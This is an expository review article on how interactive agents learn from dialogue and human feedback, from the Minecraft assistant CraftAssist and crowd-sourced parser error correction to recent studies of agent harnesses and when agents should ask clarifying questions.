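# Learning from Dialogue and Human Feedback in Interactive Agents

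## Why agents with many rare tasks need to learn from language

An interactive agent is a program that takes requests from a person, acts on them in some environment (a game, a web browser, a company's records) and can talk with the person while it works. Learning from dialogue means that the agent improves when a person answers its question, explains a word or points out a mistake. The improvement can last for the rest of the conversation or be permanent.

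Engineers normally train a machine-learning system for a task by collecting thousands or millions of examples, each labeled with the right answer. This works well for translation or object recognition, where the same task comes up repeatedly. But people can ask an assistant for almost anything, and nobody will build a dataset for a request that one person makes once. This limitation is why researchers are interested in agents that learn from language.

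By 2019, machine learning had produced systems with superhuman skill at single tasks, including some games. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (Szlam, Gray and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying the "transpose" of this: competence at many simple tasks, which people specify in ordinary language, often badly. Working out what a request means can then be harder than carrying it out. Because the agent will have met many of the tasks only a few times or never, it also needs high sample efficiency, meaning that it learns a lot from each example or interaction.

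Minecraft is a multiplayer building game in which players place and remove blocks on a coarse three-dimensional grid. It appealed to the group because tasks in it are easy to execute. The physics is simple, there are only a few hundred kinds of block, and a program can read the state of the world directly, so a script can build, say, a tower 15 blocks tall in a given spot. The agent still has to work out what the player wants. Szlam and colleagues were happy to "cheat" by using the game's internals directly if it made the language problem easier, although many researchers who used games at the time treated the environment as the challenge and frowned on such access.

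They also chose Minecraft for its players. The game had 91 million monthly users in October 2018, many of whom already built things together and talked by text chat, and some might enjoy teaching a bot if its mistakes were funny enough. Commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa face a similar variety of requests, but they are proprietary, and a failed experiment can put off customers. In *CraftAssist*, Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) released a first version of the Minecraft assistant alongside the proposal.

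### The long tail

Szlam and colleagues expected a small set of common requests (the "head" of the distribution) to make up much of what players ask for, with a great variety of rare ones (the "tail") behind it. Tasks with this pattern are long-tailed. The proposal has no figures for it, but a made-up case shows what is at stake. Suppose there are 10,000 types of task, and their popularity follows Zipf's law with exponent 1, so that the type at rank *r* receives requests in proportion to 1/*r*. Its share of all requests is then

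*p*(*r*) = 1 / (*r* × *H*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.79.

The first 100 terms of that sum add up to about 5.19, so the 100 most common types receive 5.19/9.79, or about 53%, of requests. This is a strong argument for preparing good data for those 100 tasks.

In a log of 10,000 requests, the type at rank *r* would be expected to appear about 1,022/*r* times, which is less than once for every type ranked below about 1,020. Around 7,200 of the 10,000 types would not appear at all. Yet the types below rank 1,020 together account for about 23% of requests, so users run into them often. Waiting for more data helps only slowly, because collecting a hundred examples of the rarest type would take nearly ten million requests.

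How much the tail matters depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 2, the top 100 types would receive over 99% of requests, and an agent could mostly ignore the rest.

### Four ways to train an agent

The standard training methods shape a policy, the rule (usually a trained model) that the agent uses to choose its next action or words. These methods differ in what they need from people.

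In imitation learning, a person performs the task and the policy learns to reproduce what the person did at each step. A demonstration is informative because it contains a complete solution, but somebody has to produce one for each kind of task, which brings back the dataset problem.

In reinforcement learning the agent makes attempts and receives a reward, a single number that scores how good each attempt was. Training makes the actions behind high scores more likely. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, describe a common version in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the training signal for attempt *k* is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

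*A*ₖ = (*r*ₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If every attempt in the group fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. An agent that succeeds one time in a hundred and makes eight attempts per group will fail all eight about 92% of the time. So the method is weakest on the tasks the agent cannot yet do.

Training on preference pairs uses a comparison instead of a score. Someone marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards answers like the one chosen. Comparing answers is much less work than demonstrating a good one, but if both answers are bad, the model can only learn which was less bad.

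A language model can learn a name or a rule from a single sentence that the user writes in its context window, which is the text the model takes into account when it produces its next words. This involves no training, so the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. The drawback is that the model loses what it learned once that text is gone.

### Ratings and sentences in bits

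A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose a player wants one of 1,000 objects, all equally likely as far as the agent can tell. If the player names the object, that carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. An agent that can ask only yes-or-no questions needs about ten of them, each ruling out about half of the remaining objects.

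An agent that fetches an object and then gets a thumbs up or down is much worse off. Its first guess is almost certainly wrong, so the feedback provides only about 0.01 bits of information on average, and the agent needs around 500 tries to find the right object.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Training typically gets only one bit of information from each attempt. They place written feedback between the extremes of reward and demonstration. It carries more information than a reward and takes less work to produce than a demonstration, because a critic can point to an error or name the rule an answer broke without writing out the whole solution.

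Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into theorems in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In one of their examples, a learner has to find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with *n* options for each step. They measure difficulty roughly as the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt could still reveal something about the reward that feedback on the earlier ones did not. The last column below shows the values for 5 steps and 10 options, ignoring constant factors.

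| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *n*ᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *n* × *L* | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | *L* | 5 |
| The complete solution | constant | 1 |

Most of the gain comes from moving to the second row, where the teacher only points at the mistake. This solves much of the credit assignment problem, which is working out which action, word or component caused a success or failure.

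There is some experimental support as well, though it is less clean. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave a customer-service agent 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each, and let it write notes to itself after every episode. With only a verdict of success or failure, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without such notes. When it also saw the right sequence of actions after a failure, the figure was 2.6 times. The ordering fits the theory. But a full action sequence is closer to a demonstration than to anything a customer would say, and because every task came back three times, some of the gain must be the agent looking up an answer it had already seen. Tasks in the long tail mostly don't come back. (The three also work for the company that makes the memory system.)

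All of this requires the learner to already understand the sentence. Naming one object out of 1,000 gives a listener 10 bits only if the listener knows which object the name refers to. If the name only narrows the choice to 100 candidates, it gives about 3.3 bits, and a listener who doesn't know the language gets none. Xu and colleagues include this requirement in their mathematics by assuming that the learner can check whether a possible explanation of the task is consistent with the feedback. A rating requires very little understanding, which is probably why it was the easier signal to build on for so long.

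Szlam and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by giving the agent a good deal of knowledge from the start. An agent that already understands "build" can infer from "build a smiley" that a smiley is some kind of object made of blocks. They conceded that critics might consider this approach a dead end, since scripts and hand-designed behaviours may never scale. They replied that understanding what people want is hard for separate reasons, and that researchers might as well work on it directly.

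### The gargoyle dialogue

The proposal illustrates its goal with two imagined conversations. In one, a player asks for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top, then says "stop" partway through and asks for every other block to be red. The assistant has to realise that the player wants to change the current job, not end it. It also has to notice that "every other" is the part it doesn't understand. It asks, and the player shows it a stack of blocks in alternating colours.

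In the other conversation, a player tells the assistant to go to the tower with the gargoyles. The assistant does not know the word "gargoyles", but it can see only one tower, so it walks there. It guesses that gargoyles have something to do with this tower. It then asks whether the tower has gargoyles, and the player confirms that it does.

Next the assistant asks what a gargoyle is, and the player replies that it is the monster on top of the tower. The assistant learns most from this reply: a gargoyle is an object rather than a quality such as being tall, it is part of the tower, it sits at the top, and it has some connection with the word "monster". The assistant moves to the top of the tower and asks whether this is the gargoyle, and the player says yes again. The assistant now has an example of a gargoyle and a rough idea of which blocks belong to it.

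Each yes carries at most one bit, just like a rating. But the assistant asks about guesses that the earlier sentences have made likely, whereas a rating would come after more or less blind attempts. Szlam and colleagues note that an agent could learn the same things from many objects labeled "gargoyle", or from rewards over many games. After one example, the assistant still can't know how broadly the word applies, such as whether a gargoyle has to sit on a tower or whether a statue of a cow would count.

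### Learning within one conversation, and keeping the lesson

In 2019 the group called dialogue at this level "science fiction", but a good part of it now works. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an agent that acts in three-dimensional game worlds, talks with the user and follows complex instructions given in words and pictures. The agent understands language through Gemini, a general-purpose model, whereas the Minecraft proposal planned to use hand-built parts and knowledge of the game.

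*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the gargoyle lesson. The experiment showed five models a picture of an object with an invented name, mixed in with other captioned pictures, and then asked them to name an altered version of the object. One example was often enough for the models to use the name when the object was new, but they used it less readily when the object was familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich". In a separate test, they also applied the new names to altered objects that human judges would not call by those names. The gargoyle dialogue leaves open the same question of how far a new name extends. The five models were small or older, so newer ones may well do better.

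Current models still lose track of what users tell them. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu et al., 2026) gave four recent models, including GPT-6-Luna and Kimi K3, 405 requests about real-life material such as group chats and activity logs. The models met 81% of the requirements whose wording mostly appeared in the final request, but only 67% of those they had to recover from elsewhere in the conversation. In one case, a user pasted fifty chess games and mentioned not being comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation.

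An agent can also use a lesson during a conversation without keeping it. A model may work out from a user's reply how to improve its last answer, but the improvement "is not retained once the feedback is removed" (*Different Feedback, Different Updates*, 2026). Tablan and colleagues write that an agent that solves a difficult request today "starts from zero" when the same request arrives tomorrow.

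One remedy is to save the lesson as a note outside the model. The agent then has to find the right note at the right time, and notes compete for limited space in the context window. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) cites this drawback when comparing notes with methods that change the model itself. But changing the model does not always solve the problem. When Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with feedback, the model improved on its second attempt, after the feedback, but hardly improved on its first.

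People's words can reach an agent in four main ways, and each needs its own mechanism. The agent can ask a clarifying question, before or during the task, when an instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs to know. The person can define a word or a rule, as the player does with "gargoyle". The person can also correct the agent by saying what was wrong with an action or what the agent should have done. Finally, the person can give free-form feedback, which is a comment in their own words instead of a rating or a choice from a list. One example in the Minecraft proposal is "That house is too big". The agent learns from this that something is wrong, but it has to work out how big the house should be and whether the next one should be smaller too.

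## A modular assistant that traces its errors to one part

Gray and colleagues built CraftAssist, their 2019 Minecraft assistant, as a pipeline of separate components. One component turns the player's sentence into a structured command, another stores what the assistant has seen, and others ask questions or carry out movements. A few are trained models, but most are ordinary scripts. Because the components are separate, a correction given in dialogue can only help if it reaches the one that made the mistake.

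### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose a player types "go to the blue house" into the game's chat. The assistant first checks the message for obscenities. It then runs a semantic parser, the component that turns a sentence into a logical form, which is a structured, unambiguous version that a program can execute. For this sentence the logical form has three main entries:

- the message is a command (the alternatives are a question, a piece of information to store, and chat that needs no action);
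- the action is "move";
- the destination is an object whose colour is word 3 of the sentence and whose name is word 4, counting from zero.

Because the parser points to words in the sentence, it can pass on a name or colour that never appeared in its training data.

The parser receives only text, so it produces the same logical form whether there are five blue houses nearby or none. A script called the interpreter then looks for the house in the assistant's memory, a database of objects and their properties. The assistant fills this database by scanning its surroundings. It treats connected blocks as one object if they are of types that don't occur naturally, and takes the object's colour from its most common blocks. The name "house" has to come from a player or a vision model.

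If the search succeeds, the interpreter creates a Move task with the coordinates of the house and puts it on top of the task stack. The assistant always works on the top task. The Move task uses a standard path-finding algorithm to choose the individual steps. A task can also put another task on top of itself. For example, a building task starts by adding a Move task if the assistant is too far away to place blocks. Tasks can pause, so a player can interrupt a long task with a more urgent one and the assistant can resume the long task afterwards.

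### Questions and new facts

The assistant keeps a separate stack for dialogue. If a player tells it to destroy something and the interpreter can't determine which object the player means, the interpreter puts a confirmation script on this stack. That script adds one script that asks the question and then another that waits for the reply. The player's next message goes to the waiting script, so the assistant treats "yes" as an answer and not as a new command. The interpreter can then return to the destroy command. Programmers decided in advance when the assistant should ask such questions, so it never weighs the nuisance of asking against the harm of destroying the wrong object.

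Players can also add to the memory. When a player says "that brown thing is a shed", the parser marks the message as information to store, and a script attaches the tag "shed" to the brown object. The database stores this as a triple of the object's identifier, the relation "has_tag" and the word "shed". The assistant can then find the shed by name without any training. But the tag applies only to that object, so an identical shed next door stays untagged. The assistant also stores compliments such as "that was really cool" as tags in the same way.

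All this depends on the parser, and the first version often failed on what people actually typed. *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Jernite, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes training it on 800,000 sentences generated from 3,900 templates, and on crowd workers' rephrasings of about 30,000 of them. The best models parsed about 80% of new rephrased sentences correctly. The best score was only 46.5% on commands people typed while playing with the assistant, and under 20% on commands people made up after reading a description of it. A parse counted as correct only if the whole logical form matched, so some parses marked wrong would still have led to the right action. Even so, the templates were a poor substitute for real requests.

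Real requests have to be labeled with logical forms, which few people can write by hand. Jernite and colleagues therefore built a web tool that shows workers multiple-choice questions about a sentence, so they don't need to know the grammar. Each answer leads to more specific questions, and the tool assembles the logical form from the answers. Three workers labeled each sentence, and it went into the dataset only if at least two agreed exactly.

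### Finding the component at fault

Suppose the player asks for the blue house and the assistant walks to a barn. The parser may have parsed the sentence incorrectly, the vision model may have tagged the barn as a house, or the memory search may have returned the wrong record. The assistant can learn from a thumbs down that it made a mistake, but not which part caused it.

Errors also add up along a pipeline. Suppose four components, including the parser, each work on 90% of commands and fail independently. All four work on 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of commands. The parser fails on 10% of commands, so it contributes to only 0.10/0.34, or about 29%, of the failures. If engineers sent every failed command to the people who label parses, most of the labeling would be for sentences that were already parsed correctly.

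A single neural network largely avoids this problem. Training computes how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. But that calculation can't pass through a database search or a hand-written script, so in a pipeline, an engineer usually has to find the faulty component, collect data for it and retrain it. The assistant improves only as fast as engineers can do this work, however many people use it.

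### A loop without an engineer

*droidlet* (Pratik, Chintala and colleagues, 2021) turned the Minecraft assistant into a general platform that also ran on a real robot. Researchers can replace any component, scripted or trained, without rebuilding the others. Everything the agent perceives goes through its memory, so a new vision model only has to write its results there in the right format. Pratik and colleagues also wanted every screen that displays the agent's internal state to have a labeling tool, so that anyone who noticed an error could correct it.

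In Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022), *Continual Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, crowd workers with no knowledge of the architecture took over the engineer's job of finding the fault. They used a droidlet agent in a block world that ran in a web browser. Each round, meaning one cycle of deploying the agent, collecting interactions and retraining it, went as follows:

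1. A worker spends at least five minutes giving the agent commands. The worker sees a list of things the agent can do, and instructions to be creative and varied.
2. After each command, the worker answers a short series of questions, one at a time. Did the agent carry out the task? Did it understand the command? Did it see the right objects? To help with the question about understanding, the interface reports how the parser read the command.
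3. If the worker blames the agent's understanding, the command goes to other workers, who build the correct logical form. The system splits this job into small tasks of one to three questions, each covering one part of the logical form. If the agent failed to see an object, workers get a snapshot of the scene and mark the blocks that belong to it.
4. The system adds the new labels to the training data, retrains the model and deploys it for the next round.

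The system automates all of this, including posting the jobs for workers. The questions make this possible because they cover things a user can judge, and the system converts the answers into an assessment of a component the user doesn't know about. Researchers later compared such component-level feedback with other kinds in a chatbot that searches the internet.

### What the workers caught

| Stage | Commands |
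|---|---|
| All commands | 22,685 |
| Distinct commands within the agent's abilities | 18,163 |
| Worker reported that the agent failed | 7,461 |
| Worker reported that it misunderstood the command | 2,559 |
| Other workers wrote the correct logical form | 2,403 |
| The parser's version turned out to be wrong | 2,138 |
| All known parsing errors, reported or not | 4,944 |

Sun and colleagues use these counts to work out how reliable the reports were. Of the reports that received a correct logical form, the share that were true parsing errors was

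2,138 / 2,403 ≈ 89%.

Of all the known parsing errors, the share that workers had reported was

2,138 / 4,944 ≈ 43%.

So workers rarely blamed the parser wrongly, but they missed more than half of its mistakes. The 43% is an estimate, because the researchers could count errors only in commands that somebody had labeled at some point. If the unlabeled commands also contained errors, the true share is lower.

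The parser misread at least 4,944 of the 18,163 distinct commands, or about 27%. A worker's report raised the chance that the parser was at fault from 27% to 89%, even though the workers knew nothing about the system. The absence of a report was much less informative, since about 2,800 (18%) of the roughly 15,600 commands that nobody reported as misunderstood still had a wrong logical form. Some of these errors probably did no harm, since an agent can misread "the small blue house" and still go to the right place if there is only one house. But a system that treated every unreported parse as correct would train on thousands of wrong labels.

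The table also shows that workers blamed misunderstanding for only about a third of the failures they reported. Without the questions in step 2, the other two-thirds would also have gone to the parser's labelers.

### Getting better reports

Some workers tried to get paid without doing the task properly, so Sun and colleagues required workers to pass a short qualification test, blocked submission until they had met some undisclosed criteria, and excluded those who repeatedly did poor work. The researchers also made four successive sets of changes to the interface and compared the number of parsing errors collected per dollar with the original design's.

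Shorter and clearer instructions raised the figure to 1.1 times the original. The biggest jump, to 2.5 times, came from adding status messages and making workers answer the questions about errors before giving another command. Previously, workers could forget to report a mistake or move on without reporting it. A more familiar chat window and a traffic light showing how well the worker was doing raised the figure to 3.1. Finally, lowering the base pay and adding a bonus tied to the traffic-light score raised it to 3.5, equivalent to cutting the cost of each error by 71%. Workers earned more on average and said they enjoyed the task more.

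The exact figure of 3.5 is somewhat uncertain because the original design had only 17 completed tasks, and the changes came in sequence, so other things may have changed too. The traffic light also rewarded commands that differed from earlier ones, and unusual commands are presumably more likely to confuse a parser. This helps find errors, but the collected commands were probably stranger than those of people who just want a house built.

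### Why learning only from failures went wrong

At first, the researchers retrained the parser only on new commands that it had got wrong. They found that this led to feedback effects, in which each version of the parser distorts the data used to train the next one.

Sun and colleagues don't describe these effects in detail, but a made-up example shows how they can arise. Suppose workers use the word "make" in 100 commands. The parser correctly handles the 90 that ask for something new but fails on the 10 that ask for a copy ("make another one of those"). The new training data then contains only those 10 failures, so "make" always means "copy" in it. After retraining, the parser may start parsing "make a tower" as a request for a copy. Most failures in the next round would then be requests for something new, and retraining on them would shift the parser back toward that meaning.

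The researchers fixed this by retraining on all distinct commands, including those the parser had parsed correctly, which keeps the 90 and the 10 in proportion. The drawback is that labeling every distinct command would take about 18,000 logical forms, compared with 2,403 for the reported errors, and much of that work would only confirm what the parser already does. Sun and colleagues left how to balance the two for future work.

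With this change, the updated parsers did steadily better than the original on test commands pooled from all the rounds. Workers kept using the original parser for the first five rounds, then got the newly trained one in each round from the sixth. An extended version of the study added a vision model from the eleventh round. Its first training data was simple shapes, such as cubes and spheres, placed by a script in an empty world. Workers reported 695 vision errors, others marked the right blocks for 469 of them, and this model improved too.

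However, the updated parser did worse than the original on the original test data, even though it was trained on more examples. This is probably because the original and new commands came from different situations. Most of the original commands came from people imagining what they might ask an assistant, while the new ones came from people who were using the agent, could see what it had just done and gave it several commands in a row. Training on more and more of the new commands made the parser better at handling commands like them, but worse at handling the imagined ones.

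To fix this, the researchers added a final round of tuning, which they called "re-biasing". After training the parser on all the data for 100 passes, they trained it for another 10 on the original data alone. The parser then scored almost as well as the original on the old test and kept some, but not all, of its improvement on new commands. Whether re-biasing is worth doing depends on what the agent is for. If people will only use it interactively, the newer test is the better guide, and the loss on imagined commands hardly matters.

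### One model or many parts

Gray and colleagues gave practical reasons for their pipeline. Walking to a distant object can take hundreds of steps, but a known algorithm finds them easily, so the assistant doesn't need to learn them. Sentences paired with logical forms are also cheaper to collect than recordings of people playing, and a programmer can inspect the database to see what information the assistant has stored about the world.

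The grammar of logical forms limits what the assistant can do. To add an ability, someone has to extend the grammar, write code to carry out the new action and label more sentences. A model that maps words and images directly to actions might only need more data. Sun and colleagues' loop doesn't remove this limit. If a worker says "let's play chess", no logical form expresses the request, so nobody can label it correctly. Their count of 18,163 leaves out such commands. Workers taught the agent to understand more ways of asking for things it could already do, but not to do new things, which is a serious limitation for an assistant that should handle rare tasks.

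*SIMA 2* instead uses a single fine-tuned Gemini model, which receives video frames and instructions and produces reasoning, dialogue, and keyboard and mouse actions. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red one. CraftAssist could have copied "ripe tomato" as the colour, but its memory search would have found no match unless someone had written a rule for that phrase. SIMA 2 also completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game it had not trained on, without access to the game's internal data.

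A more general argument for merging perception with language is that a system loses a good deal of information when it converts images or sounds into words before reasoning about them, as *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) points out. CraftAssist's memory is an extreme case. Once a building is reduced to the tags "house" and "blue", the interpreter can't check whether its roof looks like a tomato.

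Training one model for everything also has drawbacks. Without special training, Gemini models completed only 3% to 7% of the SIMA team's tasks. The training that fixed this lowered the model's scores by a relative 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. Retraining CraftAssist's parser can't damage its path-finding, because the two share no parameters. But the parser itself can still lose earlier skills, as the parser of Sun and colleagues did when it got worse at its own old test.

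*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related problem in robotics. It argues that controlling a robot requires very fast responses, while reasoning about a scene benefits from a large model and detailed images. When one model has to do both, training tends to favour fast control over reasoning. The paper recommends some structural way to protect the reasoning part. The SIMA team made a similar compromise by using a small, fast Gemini model for the agent. In some experiments, they added a larger Gemini model that periodically processed the recent video, wrote instructions for the agent and kept a running summary as its memory.

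### What language-model agents have kept

Today's language-model agents have largely dropped the semantic parser and the scripted conversation, since the model interprets the request and writes the reply. The remaining parts around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, are its standing instructions, tools, memory, and sometimes separate steps for planning or checking.

For coding, much of this seems optional. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and does nothing to manage long conversations. Another, Claude Code, adds specialized tools, long instructions and automatic summaries. On a large set of programming tasks, the two differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average across four models. Changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as running the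 same one twice. Some pairings of model and harness did matter, since the third harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the scaffold had little effect when it ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 32% for the task itself. But the choice of model explained only 2.7%, so the models and scaffolds tested may have been too similar.

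Older and smaller models are more sensitive to the components around them. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With a small Llama model on a question-answering task, tools alone scored 0.233, while all five components together scored 0.177. With the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, the configurations tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Tools mattered most, which makes sense because a model can't look something up by reasoning alone.

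Memory seems worth keeping when a task is long and the environment keeps changing. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built agents from interchangeable modules for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action, much as droidlet had done. In a simulated delivery job, an agent using GPT-5 mini earned 8.54 an hour with a basic memory that mostly returned raw records, and 30.67 with a more organized one. The gain depended on the reasoning method, and was smaller and less consistent with simple step-by-step reasoning. So testing each component separately may not reveal which one is limiting the agent's performance.

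Credit assignment between parts is still a problem, although the parts are now more often steps in a long record than separate modules. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs with dozens or hundreds of steps, in which one early decision may have caused the failure. Experts can label that decision, but this is expensive and they often disagree.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one component invents a fact and a checker fails to catch it, the checker counts as the cause, because until then the system could still have recovered. Someone who wanted to retrain the first component would probably prefer a different rule. Sun and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by asking about a single command at a time.

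Asking another language model to find the fault works only some of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on records of failed runs by teams of agents. On records averaging 9 steps, the models identified the agent at fault 57% to 67% of the time and the exact step 43% to 52% of the time. On records averaging 29 steps, they identified the exact step only 25% to 39% of the time, though the percentages suggest there were just 28 of these records. The crowd workers had an easier job because they judged one short action right after it happened and knew what they had meant by the command.

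Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models carry more information about the fault than appears in their answers. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 7B found the failing step in 48% of the shorter records, while the model itself answered correctly only 14% of the time with the best prompt. Training such a classifier, however, requires failed runs with the faulty step already marked.

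## When an agent should ask and how it learns to

Tracing a failure to its cause is slow and often unreliable. Some failures happen because the agent guessed at something the user could have told it in a few words, and the agent could avoid these by asking. But questions take up the user's time, and an agent that checks every detail may be more trouble than doing the job oneself. CraftAssist asked questions only where its programmers had scripted them. An agent that handles many rare tasks needs a more general way to decide whether an answer is worth interrupting the user for.

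### The value of a question

The usual approach, from decision theory, defines the value of a question as the expected result with the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without it, minus a penalty for asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula but leaves out the penalty and limits the number of questions instead.

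Suppose a player says "destroy the red cube" and there are two red cubes. Destroying the right one is worth 10, destroying the wrong one costs 20, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking costs 1. The agent is 60% confident that it knows which cube the player means. Its options are:

- act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- do nothing: 0
- ask, then destroy the right cube: 10 − 1 = 9

Without the answer, the agent's best choice is to do nothing, so the question is worth 10 − 0 − 1 = 9.

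Now suppose the agent is 95% confident and the penalty for a mistake is only 1, perhaps because the player can easily replace the cube. Acting yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45, while asking still yields 9. The value of asking is 10 − 9.45 − 1 = −0.45, so the agent should act.

Confidence alone doesn't settle the matter. If the agent is right with probability *p* and a mistake costs *L*, acting beats asking when

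(1 − *p*) × (10 + *L*) < 1.

If the penalty for a mistake is 1, the agent should act when it is more than about 91% confident. If the penalty is 20, it should act only above about 97%. At 95% confidence, it should therefore act in the first case and ask in the second. No fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask when less than 90% sure", gets both cases right.

A question can also be informative without helping the agent decide. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers may give it a full bit of information, but the answer can't change its choice. Asking for the latest acceptable arrival time could change which flight it picks.

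The calculations above assume that the player answers correctly and the agent understands the reply. If the agent still picks the wrong cube 20% of the time after hearing the answer, asking in the first case yields only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. The value of a question therefore depends on how well the agent understands the reply as well as on the request.

### Several questions in a row

One answer is often not enough. Suppose there are four red cubes, all equally likely to be the right one, and the agent can ask only yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining cubes. The penalty is again 20 for a mistake, and it is 1 for each question. After one question, two cubes remain, and destroying either would yield an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. The agent would do better to do nothing, which leaves it with a net loss of 1 for the question. After a second question,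 it knows which cube to destroy, and its total reward is 10 − 2 = 8. An agent that evaluated one question at a time would miss this reward because it would never ask the first question.

To plan ahead, the agent can keep a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each possible goal, and compare two quantities at every turn:

*V*(*b*) = the larger of (best expected result of acting now) and (expected *V*(*b*′) after the best question, minus its cost),

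where *b*′ is the belief after the reply. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, spell out what is hidden in a conversation. The situation consists of the task the user really wants, how much of it the user has worked out or expressed so far, and everything both sides have written. The agent sees only the last of these. At each turn it either sends another message or commits to carrying out the task.

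Nobody can compute *V* exactly for open-ended requests, because there are too many possible goals, questions and replies. Researchers instead train models to ask good questions and hope the result comes close.

### What agents do when something is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) measured how current agents cope with incomplete instructions. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) either ambiguous or missing. Each version was run three times with every combination of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

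A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the constraints in the complete version, including any it had not been told. If an agent asked a question, it got no reply. To estimate what asking could have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version.

| Incomplete part | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
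|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero in the last row is a harsh score, because the environments included tools that broke the unstated rules, and a person might have used them too. But we can still use the row to estimate how often agents asked. No run succeeded, so the whole estimated gain of 3.2 points comes from runs where the agent asked something. If those runs would have succeeded about 76.5% of the time with full information, agents asked in only about 4% of runs. For missing goals, the same calculation gives roughly a third of runs.

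The difference makes sense because an agent can't get far without a goal and so notices when one is missing, while nothing in a request points to a rule that the user forgot to mention. An agent that assigns no probability to such a rule will also see no value in asking about it. This seriously limits the whole approach, because the formula can only use the agent's own beliefs.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna did best with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five on the average of the incomplete versions. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, against 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Liu and Han had found that changing the harness made little difference on average for ordinary coding tasks, but it seems to matter more for whether an agent asks.

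Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a similar weakness. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what real users leave out. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks, and in 176 cases their final request included information missing from their first. The first request lacked scope, such as a time period or population, in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

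The team then removed the same kinds of information from requests in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Leaving out the scope or the right term usually made the reports significantly worse at meeting the original need, while leaving out preferences did less harm. The citations still supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not reveal that a report answered a somewhat different question.

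All three agents most often showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of four conditions. Agents may notice only the larger gaps, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The study left out closed research products, some of which may ask more.

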